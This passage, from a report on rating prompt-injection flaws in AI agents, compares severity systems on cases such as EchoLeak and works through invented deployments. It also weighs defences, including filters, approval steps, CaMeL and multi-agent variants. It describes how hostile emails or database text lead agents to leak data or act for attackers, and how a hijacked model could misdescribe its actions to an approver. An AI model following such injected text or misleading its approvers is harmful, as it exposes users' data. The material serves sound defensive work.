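- **Missing records.** In another example, the flaw is that agents fail to keep proper logs. The missing logs raise the CVSS score, because they count as a Low loss of integrity, and they also earn the full point for Opacity.
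- **Existing protections.** Microsoft's filters are a reason to rate EchoLeak's Attack Complexity as High, which lowers the CVSS score. An assessor who also called them partial mitigation would get 6.4 instead of 7.7. Counting them only as mitigation, and leaving them out of the CVSS score, would give 7.2.

Counting an agent's properties twice often has little effect. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 can gain at most 0.6 points before it reaches the maximum of 10. At a CVSS score of 5.0, however, each factor counted in full adds almost half a point.

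The formula also makes flaws harder to rank. Under CVSS, three of OWASP's ten worked examples are Critical, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low, while under AIVSS seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within the same band as equivalent, so a team with these ten flaws would have seven tied for first priority.

OWASP gives this advice because the scores are ordinal, which means they rank flaws but don't show how far apart two flaws are. It warns against averaging scores for the same reason. But the formula adds up ten factors that are also only ordered categories. Adding them treats a move from no autonomy to limited autonomy as equal to a move from partial logs to none, and OWASP offers no evidence that the two moves are equal.

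In one OWASP example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal through conversation, and AIVSS raises the CVSS score from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP rates User Interaction as Active because the attacker has to take part in the conversation. However, CVSS counts only interaction by people other than the attacker, so the value should probably be None, which would raise the base score. Part of the gap between the CVSS and AIVSS scores therefore probably comes from an error in the CVSS score.

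#### Do assessors agree?

There is some evidence that different people reach the same AIVSS severity band. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, tested this. One person scored the threats first. After two practice examples, eight others from universities and industry rated them by filling in the CVSS metrics and the ten agent factors, and the researchers worked out the band. The resulting band matched the original in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%).

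The 92.5% agreement looks much better than the results Wunder and colleagues found for CVSS, but the comparison is unfair to CVSS. Wunder and colleagues looked at individual metrics as well as severity, whereas a match between bands can hide many disagreements. For example, two assessors who both gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 7.0 would both rate it High even if one had a factor sum of 0 and the other 6.5. If most of the payment threats were in one band, as in OWASP's examples, many ratings would also match by chance, which the 92.5% doesn't correct for. The raters also didn't have to choose a threat multiplier or mitigation factor, although the mitigation factor can move a score by a whole band.

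The test suggests that trained people can apply the factors fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that a flaw with a higher AIVSS score does more harm.

### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft uses a table to give AI flaws ratings such as Critical or Important. The rating depends on the type of flaw, what it lets an attacker do, and whether a user has to take part.

Microsoft's 2023 *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* states that being able to inject text into a prompt is not in itself a vulnerability. At that time, an injection counted only if it substantially changed the model's behaviour. Adding irrelevant information did not qualify, but an instruction that made the model do a completely different task did. Microsoft called this "command injection", the term it later used in EchoLeak's CVE.

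The table that Microsoft was using by late 2024 sets a stricter test, because the injection must also have a specific security impact:

| What the injection allows | User interaction | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing another user's data, or taking privileged actions as that user | None, for example zero-click | Critical |
| The same | Some, for example one or more clicks | Important |
| Influencing the model's output | Not specified | Content-related issue |

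Without this rule, every AI product would have a permanent vulnerability that its vendor could not fix, because researchers can get almost any model to follow injected text some of the time. The rule directs attention to what the vendor can control, such as the routes by which data can leave.

The table's weakness is that it doesn't appear to cover misleading answers, which can do serious harm. For example, an attacker's email might make an assistant give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier. No data has leaked and the assistant has taken no action, so this appears to be a content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses separately under its responsible AI principles. The 2023 announcement had promised a higher severity when a manipulated answer reached another user or affected decisions about other people.

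It is unclear from the table whether a routine request counts as interaction. EchoLeak is Critical if only clicks and similar actions count, and Important if "no user interaction" means the user does nothing. Microsoft published the flaw as Critical and set User Interaction to None in its CVSS vector, which suggests it doesn't count an ordinary question as interaction. SearchLeak, which needed a click, would be Important.

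Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so a low success rate could affect its decision, but the table doesn't show how. The rating doesn't depend on how much data the assistant can read. Microsoft reserves the right to classify flaws outside the table at its discretion, and it reports no test of whether two of its assessors would give the same flaw the same rating. Other vendors could copy the table, but an outside researcher can only predict what rating Microsoft will give.

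### SSVC: a deadline instead of a score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree, a short series of questions that lead to a decision about what to do. Different organisations can use different trees. In June 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-04, a directive that requires US federal agencies to set patching priorities by four factors (CISA, 2026). CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* turns these factors into four questions, each with two possible answers. EchoLeak was a year old by then, but it is a good test of the tree.

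**Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?** No. OpenCVE, a public vulnerability database, confirms that EchoLeak is not on the list.

**Is the affected system publicly exposed?** The tree counts a system as exposed if untrusted people can access it over a public network. Copilot is hard to classify because it answered only signed-in employees, yet any stranger could give it text to read by sending an email. The definition fits a web server much better than an assistant that reads its user's mail.

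**Can attackers reliably automate the attack?** The answer is Yes if they can automate finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. CISA answered Yes for EchoLeak. An attacker could send the same email to many addresses, although exploitation had to wait for each employee to ask a question.

**Is the technical impact partial or total?** CISA first chose Partial on 11 June 2025, the day Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak. Its current entry in GCVE, dated three days later, lists Total, with no reason for the change. Total means complete control of the software's behaviour or disclosure of all the information on the system. EchoLeak exposed only what Copilot had in its context at the time, so Partial seems the better fit.

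CISA's entry doesn't include a decision, because that depends partly on the organisation. The table shows where the tree leads if attackers can automate EchoLeak and the flaw isn't on CISA's list.

| Technical impact | Copilot is publicly exposed | Copilot is not publicly exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| Partial | 14 days | 60 days |

The question about exposure therefore makes the most difference. With CISA's answer of Total, an agency would have three days if it thought an incoming email counted as public access and 60 days if it did not. If evidence of real attacks led CISA to add the flaw to its list and its other answers stayed the same, the agency would have three days either way and would also have to check whether an attacker had already got in.

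SSVC makes some allowance for attacks that seldom work. If an attack has only an "importantly low" chance of giving total control, the impact counts as Partial. For a publicly exposed system, this could extend the deadline from three days to 14. SSVC's decision tree doesn't define "importantly low" as a number, so analysts would have to agree on a threshold before they could use a measured success rate.

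The larger problem is that customers had nothing to patch, so no deadline could have made a federal agency safer. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch. An agency that learned of such a flaw before the vendor fixed it would have to decide for itself whether to switch off the assistant.

Deadlines make more sense for the provider of a hosted service, because the provider can fix it. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, responded to the directive by requiring providers to adopt new rules for handling vulnerabilities by 7 December 2026. These rules set priorities in a similar way to the directive.

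### EPSS: how likely is exploitation?

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a published CVE in the next 30 days. A severe flaw can still have a low EPSS score if attackers show no interest in it. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which describes an earlier version of EPSS, lists the system's advantages over vendors' own ratings: the scores cover all published flaws, change daily and are free to use.

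EPSS uses a machine-learning model, rather than a questionnaire, to find patterns in past exploitation and apply them to every CVE. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that the model uses about 1,400 signals, including data from collections of exploits. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) mentions that the developers check the predictions against evidence of around 12,000 flaws exploited each month.

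EPSS has the best evidence of the four systems because its predictions can be tested against what happens. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the fifth version in June 2026 and reported a score of 0.633, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data. On this measure, random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect prediction scores 1. Empirical Security produces the EPSS scores and sells related services, so it was testing its own model. The result also covers all kinds of software, so the few AI flaws among more than 318,000 CVEs would hardly affect it.

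EPSS probably works less well for hosted AI services because it scores only published CVEs. A flaw that a vendor fixes without a CVE, as OpenAI did with ShadowLeak, gets no score. A flaw with a CVE number can also go unscored if the number has no record in the official CVE list. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 such numbers that had appeared in public.

Evidence of exploitation is also harder to collect, because much of it is on the provider's servers. EPSS takes published exploit code into account too, but an attack on an assistant may consist of a few paragraphs of prose that nobody posts as code. If few attacks on hosted assistants appear in the data because they are hard to detect, EPSS's model may underestimate how common they are.

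A different problem is that EchoLeak's EPSS score rose even though Microsoft had already fixed the flaw for every customer and the original attack email should no longer work. The score was about 0.13% in early July 2025, a month after disclosure. OpenCVE has since shown 8.8%, and GCVE lists 7.17% for 16 November 2026, which is higher than about 94% of all CVEs.

EchoLeak's EPSS score can't be a realistic estimate of successful attacks. The attention the flaw received may have raised the score, but the cause can't be determined from the published score alone. EchoLeak's CVE record tags Copilot as an exclusively hosted service. If EPSS uses this tag at all, it wasn't enough to bring the score close to zero.

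### The four systems compared

| | AIVSS | Microsoft's table | SSVC, CISA's tree | EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Severity of a flaw in a particular agent | Severity of a flaw in a Microsoft product | How soon to fix a flaw | Chance of exploitation within 30 days |
| Who can apply it | Anyone who knows the agent well | Microsoft | Any organisation, starting from CISA's answers | Anyone can look up a score, if the flaw has a CVE |
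| Does the success rate count? | No | Perhaps, as part of ease of exploitation | Roughly, if the chance of total control is very low | Not directly |
| Do the agent's permissions count? | Yes, but read access only through CVSS | Only through what the attacker can do | Only through technical impact | Not directly |
| Supporting evidence | A small test of agreement on severity bands | No published test | Comparisons with other systems | Developer's tests against observed exploitation |
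| Result for EchoLeak | 7.7 (High) | Critical, if a question isn't interaction | 3 to 60 days | 7.17% in November 2026 |

Such different results are normal for ordinary software too. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared how CVSS, SSVC, EPSS and Microsoft's Exploitability Index rated 600 Microsoft flaws. The Exploitability Index rates how likely attackers are to exploit a Microsoft flaw. After the researchers sorted the results into levels, the systems agreed about as often as they would by chance. SSVC's own results agreed only weakly with each other when the researchers changed how much they assumed the affected system mattered to the organisation's mission and the public's well-being.

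The four systems can disagree without any of them being wrong. A flaw can be severe but unlikely to attract attackers, and an organisation can have good reasons to fix a less severe one first. A team therefore can't substitute one system for another, or confirm a CVSS score by checking that EPSS is also high.

SSVC also separates flaws less finely than a score does. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) found that SSVC put more of the flaws in a single category than any other system it compared. Those categories may be enough to set deadlines, but a team with 50 flaws due in 14 days still has to choose which to fix first. EPSS instead gave most flaws very low probabilities and a few very high ones.

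### One common scale or a separate one for AI?

The main argument for a common scale is that a security team has to rank AI flaws alongside all its others. If it scored ordinary flaws with CVSS and AI flaws with AIVSS, the AI flaws would move up the list partly because of the change of scale. OWASP's example of a poisoned agent memory rises from 5.8 to 8.9 under AIVSS, while an ordinary flaw scored at 5.8 would stay there. OWASP warns that the two scores are not directly comparable, but AIVSS uses the same range and severity band names as CVSS, so people are likely to compare them anyway.

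Even scores from two versions of CVSS can be confusing to compare. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* compared 113 flaws that had scores under both versions 2 and 3. The average exploitability score was 8.26 under version 2 and 2.89 under version 3. The lower average doesn't mean the flaws had become harder to exploit, because the maximum exploitability score is 10 in version 2 and only 3.9 in version 3.

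AI vulnerabilities also often involve ordinary software flaws. Three of the four controls that failed in EchoLeak were conventional web defences. A separate scale for AI would force analysts to decide whether such a vulnerability counted as an AI flaw before they could score it. Microsoft avoided this by adding AI categories to its existing classification. It still treats the theft of a model through badly configured storage as ordinary information disclosure.

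The case for an AI-specific system is that a CVSS base score leaves out facts that engineers need. Environmental metrics can show that an organisation has more to lose, but they can't record whether an agent keeps memories between sessions or can change its own instructions. AIVSS requires assessors to check for these properties. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because a patch alone would leave most of the risk in place. This advice suits prompt injection because vendors can usually block an attack route but can't remove the cause.

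The ten factors are more useful than the score AIVSS calculates from them. An engineer can act on knowing that an agent sends email without approval, but an increase from 7.0 to 7.7 doesn't show what to change. A team can record the factors beside a CVSS score, which keeps all its flaws on the same scale and avoids relying on AIVSS's untested weights. OWASP may be moving partly in this direction. It is drafting an SSVC-based method for AI agents, which it intends people to use with AIVSS scores.

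## How should an organisation assess a flaw in its own AI agent?

An organisation should assess the flaw in its own configuration of the agent, because a vendor's base score assumes a reasonable worst case across all customers. In the invented example below, a flaw with a base score of 9.3 scores 5.5 in an assistant that only summarises public mail and 8.8 in an agent that can read mail and files and send messages. The organisation also has to decide how much its defences help, which is harder because many published tests overstate their effectiveness.

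### A six-step assessment

The steps below draw on published attacks, tests of defences and the CVSS standard. They are not an established method, and nobody has tested whether two assessors following them would reach the same result.

1. Identify the trigger. Find out whether the agent processes outside content on a schedule or on arrival, only when a user makes a request, or only after a click.
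2. List who can place content before the agent. This includes anyone who can email it, invite its user to a meeting, fill in a web form or publish a page it may open. It also includes suppliers of skills, and other agents that may pass on a stranger's text.
3. List what the agent can read, change and send. Count its memory, and count routes that don't look like sending, such as loading an image or creating a calendar event that outsiders can see.
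4. Measure the attack success rate over repeated trials, with the model, tools and settings that staff use. Decide beforehand what counts as a success, for example a message to a test address that the organisation controls.
5. Separate hard boundaries from filters. A defence is a hard boundary only if it would still hold when the model did everything the attacker wanted.
6. Score the flaw and record the assumptions. Keep the full vector, the model version, the test dates and the evidence for each defence that affected the score. Note any disputed choices, such as whether a routine request counts as interaction.

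The assessment goes out of date when the vendor changes the model or an employee connects another service, so someone has to be responsible for repeating it. An organisation that built its own agent has no vendor's score to start from, so it must also choose the base values.

### Adjusting a base score in CVSS version 4.0

FIRST leaves two groups of metrics to the organisation that uses the product. The Threat group covers what attackers are known to be doing, and the Environmental group covers the organisation's own set-up.

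The Threat group has a single metric, Exploit Maturity, with four values:

- Attacked means that someone has reported an attempted or successful attack, or that a tool exists to make attacks easier.
- Proof-of-Concept means that exploit code is public, but there are no known attempts or tools.
- Unreported means that there is no known public exploit code, attempt or tool.
- Not Defined means that the analyst has no reliable information. The formula treats it as Attacked.

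The default is too pessimistic for most software. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* (2026), from the FIRST group that develops CVSS (the CVSS SIG), reports that only 3 to 5% of CVEs have known exploits. It recommends looking for exploits in CISA's list and in public collections of exploit code.

These sources are less useful for hosted assistants, because attacks on them leave little public evidence. A customer who finds no reports should usually choose Not Defined, unless the provider has searched its logs and shared the result.

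The Environmental group still consists of ratings for the organisation's needs and "modified" values that replace base values. Version 4.0 assumes a High need for confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the ratings can only lower a score, whereas a High rating in version 3.1 could raise it. Modified values can raise or lower the score. If a vendor chose Passive interaction because users normally ask the assistant a question, a company that runs the assistant on a timer should change the value to None.

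The CVSS SIG recommends validating a control before using it to adjust a score. In one of the guide's examples, a score drops from 9.3 to 0.1 after credit for a full set of controls and no reported exploit. Analysts should take the definitions from FIRST's specification, because another example in the guide labels Proof-of-Concept as "Unproven", a value that version 4.0 doesn't have.

FIRST also asks organisations to label their scores. A score from base metrics alone is CVSS-B, and one that includes Threat and Environmental metrics is CVSS-BTE. Without the label, a colleague may compare an adjusted score with an unadjusted one.

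### One flaw in two deployments

Suppose a vendor sells an office suite that combines mail, file storage and an AI agent that processes each email on arrival. A flaw lets an outsider's email control the agent. The vendor treats the suite as one system and publishes a base score of 9.3 (Critical). In the score's vector, every metric that describes how the attack works has its most severe value. The losses of confidentiality and integrity are rated High, with no loss of availability and no harm to other systems.

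A researcher has published a working example, and the vendor has searched its logs and found no attacks. Exploit Maturity is therefore Proof-of-Concept for every customer.

One customer is a town council that publishes every comment it receives on planning applications. Its agent reads the mailbox for these comments and writes a daily summary for a planning officer, who also reads the comments. The agent can't open other mail or files, edit anything or send messages. The other customer is a property company whose agent reads staff mail and files, edits documents and replies to clients without approval.

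| | Vendor's base score | Town council | Property company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit Maturity | Not Defined | Proof-of-Concept | Proof-of-Concept |
| Confidentiality loss | High | None, since all the mail is public | High |
| Integrity loss | High | Low, since only the summary can change | High |
| Score | 9.3 (Critical) | 5.5 (Medium) | 8.8 (High) |
| Decision | | Keep the assistant running and wait for the fix | Suspend the agent until the vendor fixes the flaw or hard boundaries are in place |

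The calculations follow Debian's *cvss4.py* and use the same Debian table of set scores as the EchoLeak calculation. The council's values belong to set 002211, which scores 5.5 with no further reduction. The company's values belong to set 000210, which scores 8.9 before any reduction. The company's impact is two of seven steps below the most severe in that set. The gap to the next set is 0.9 points, which gives 0.9 × 2/7 = 0.257. Averaging this with three zeros gives a reduction of 0.064, so the final score is 8.836, rounded to 8.8.

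The council's score depends heavily on how it rates a misleading summary. If the officer relied on the summary alone, an attacker could hide objections to a building project, so a High integrity loss would be reasonable and the score would be 7.7. If the council decided that a distorted summary was not an integrity loss, the score would be 0. The council should record why it chose Low, because that rating stops being valid if the officer stops reading the comments.

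If each agent read its mail only when someone asked it to, user interaction would be Passive, and the scores would fall to 2.1 for the council and 7.3 for the company. The company could then protect itself by telling staff not to use the agent, instead of switching it off.

Evidence about attackers has a much larger effect on the council's score than on the company's:

| Exploit Maturity | Town council | Property company |
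|---|---|---|
| Attacked or Not Defined | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| Proof-of-Concept | 5.5 | 8.8 |
| Unreported | 2.7 | 8.0 |

The company's decision would be the same in all three rows because its agent can leak client files and send messages in the company's name, even if no attacks have been reported.

### How much credit each defence deserves

The next table shows how the property company's score of 8.8 would change if it credited one defence at a time, assuming each defence works as described.

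| Defence | Modified value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Attack Complexity High | 8.1 |
| Agent can't send data out, but can still edit files | Confidentiality loss None | 7.7 |
| Agent reads only colleagues' mail | Privileges Required Low | 7.3 |
| A person approves every message and edit | User Interaction Active | 7.2 |
| Agent can neither send data out nor edit files | Confidentiality loss None, integrity loss Low | 5.5 |

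The company shouldn't choose its defences by these numbers. Human approval lowers the score more than blocking all outgoing data does, even though a person can approve a malicious message by mistake. The score of 7.3 is based on the assumption that an attacker might take over a colleague's account. A company that ruled this out could set all the losses to None and score the flaw at 0.

#### Injection filters and model training

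Filters tested only against fixed attacks look stronger than they are. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine configurations against an automated attacker that learned from each response. The attacker sent its requests directly and tried to extract three secrets from the system instructions, making ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. The target was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off.

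An input filter that combined fixed patterns with a classifier was the first defence to fail badly, after 39 rounds. Telling the model never to reveal secrets failed after 49 rounds, and marking the user's text as data failed after 84. Giving system instructions a higher priority lasted 247 rounds, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted 277. The order may be partly due to chance, since the researchers appear to have run each test only once.

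These results bear on Reddy and Gujral's proposal for a hard separation between external and internal content. One method they suggest is to put markers around external text and tell the model not to obey it. This works only if the model follows that instruction, so it doesn't provide a hard separation. Leaving the external text out of the prompt would provide one.

Combining weak defences still helped. When Deep and colleagues combined all of them except an output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none leaked a secret. An organisation has good reason to install filters, even though they can't guarantee safety.

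However, a filter should rarely lower the CVSS score. A classifier that misses some ordinary attacks doesn't meet FIRST's definition of High Attack Complexity, because an attacker may get past it without trying to. The company can record the filter's measured benefit beside the score.

Model training can also make attacks less likely to succeed, but a hijacked agent can still do just as much harm. In Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rates differed by a factor of ten. Deep and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted for 300 rounds before it leaked all three secrets in one response, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all theirs within ten rounds. Each model attacked itself in that test, so Claude may have done better partly because it was a weaker attacker.

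#### User approval

An approval step counts as a safeguard only if it covers every harmful action. If the property company's agent asks for approval before sending a message but not before editing a contract, an attacker can still change the contract unnoticed. The request must also appear before the action, which it did not in one version of the attack on the Comet browser.

When a person must approve an agent's action, ordinary software, not the model, should show the exact recipient and content, because a hijacked model could misdescribe the action. Even then, people who approve dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them. Approval therefore suits rare, serious actions such as payments better than everyday replies, where it also takes up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

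#### Least privilege and blocked outbound channels

Removing a permission is the most dependable defence because it works however the attacker words the email. If the property company's agent has no access to contracts, no injection can make it leak them. The drawback is easy to predict, since the agent can no longer help with contracts.

Blocking outbound channels can be just as strong a defence, but only if the block has no gaps. EchoLeak got through two filters and a list of trusted domains, and Perplexity's first fix for the PleaseFix flaw missed another address format. A company should give this defence full credit only after testing every outbound channel, including services on its trusted list.

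Output filters are weaker than their test results suggest. In the study by Deep and colleagues, a filter that blocked any response containing text from the system instructions had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But the researchers detected leaks in much the same way, by searching for exact text, so a response that paraphrased or encoded a secret would have passed the filter and been counted as safe. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing.

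Such a filter is useful for protecting a short list of passwords, but much less useful for the property company, which would have to recognise every sensitive sentence in its clients' files.

### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that controls the tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it divides the work:

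1. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside content. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step requires reading outside text, a quarantined model with no tools extracts what the plan needs, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the organisation's policies.

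Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a channel and send him a meeting time. A hostile message in the channel can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never sees it. But the message might still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. Only a policy can stop this, such as one that forbids sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources. That policy would also block the user's legitimate request, so someone has to decide which exceptions to allow.

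In testing, an agent protected by CaMeL completed seven percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent, which is a moderate reduction. CaMeL would do little for the town council, because the council's assistant has no tools to misuse and the quarantined model could still write a misleading summary.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted, but included the summary in its written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

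The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. They compared the designs with five models in a test that they adapted for groups of agents:

| Design | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The 0.2% could mislead a company that runs several agents, because it is an average over the attacks in the test, and an attacker who knows about the gap between agents would use the attack that exploits it. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that multi-CaMeL makes agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models.

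CaMeLoT adds a check before the plan runs. It searches the program's possible paths for any that break a rule, such as a rule requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If it finds such a path, it rejects the plan and returns it to the privileged model for repair. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only on reaching the forbidden step, after carrying out the earlier ones. The check simplifies how loops behave, so Nikolaou and colleagues accept that it may block some safe plans.

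An assessment should credit a design like CaMeL for the specific actions it makes impossible. The property company should therefore rate a loss as None only if a policy covers every tool that could cause it and no other agent can bypass the policy.

### How many clean trials are enough?

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

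(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials with no success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single success in 300 trials raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran only five trials when they retested a known attack against agents that used CaMeL. None succeeded, but those trials alone can't rule out a success rate of 45%. CaMeL's design is a better reason for confidence, because the attack needed the agent to add a step to its plan and CaMeL prevents that.

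The trials must also be independent. Suppose a team tests 30 different emails ten times each. If every email either always works or always fails, the 300 trials count as only 30, and the limit rises from 1.0% to 9.5%. Different emails are more informative than repeats, but some repetition is necessary because a model can respond differently to the same text.

An adaptive attacker weakens the inference further, because the limit applies only to attacks like those tested, and someone who studies the agent's responses will move on to attacks the testers never tried. In the study by Deep and colleagues, the defence that repeated its security rules had a leak rate of 0.4% over 25 rounds, and the leaks were minor. Over 277 rounds the rate was 3.8%, and the attacker obtained nearly everything. The defences that failed broke down suddenly after long periods with almost no leaks, so a team that stopped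 after 250 attempts would have had little warning.

A team can give skilled testers several hundred attempts and let them learn from each failure, since more trials with the same attacks won't solve this problem. It should report how many attempts the testers made and what they knew about the agent, because a better attacker could still succeed more often. For a hard boundary, inspecting the code and trying to break the rule directly is more informative than sending hundreds of emails.

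In the invented example, 300 trials without a successful attack would change neither customer's decision. The council could tolerate the flaw even if every attack worked, because its officer reads the comments anyway. The property company could not rely on an upper limit of 1% on the success rate, because an attacker who succeeded 1% of the time would probably need no more than 100 emails. The success rate matters more in intermediate cases, such as an agent that can message only colleagues, or when a company is choosing between models.
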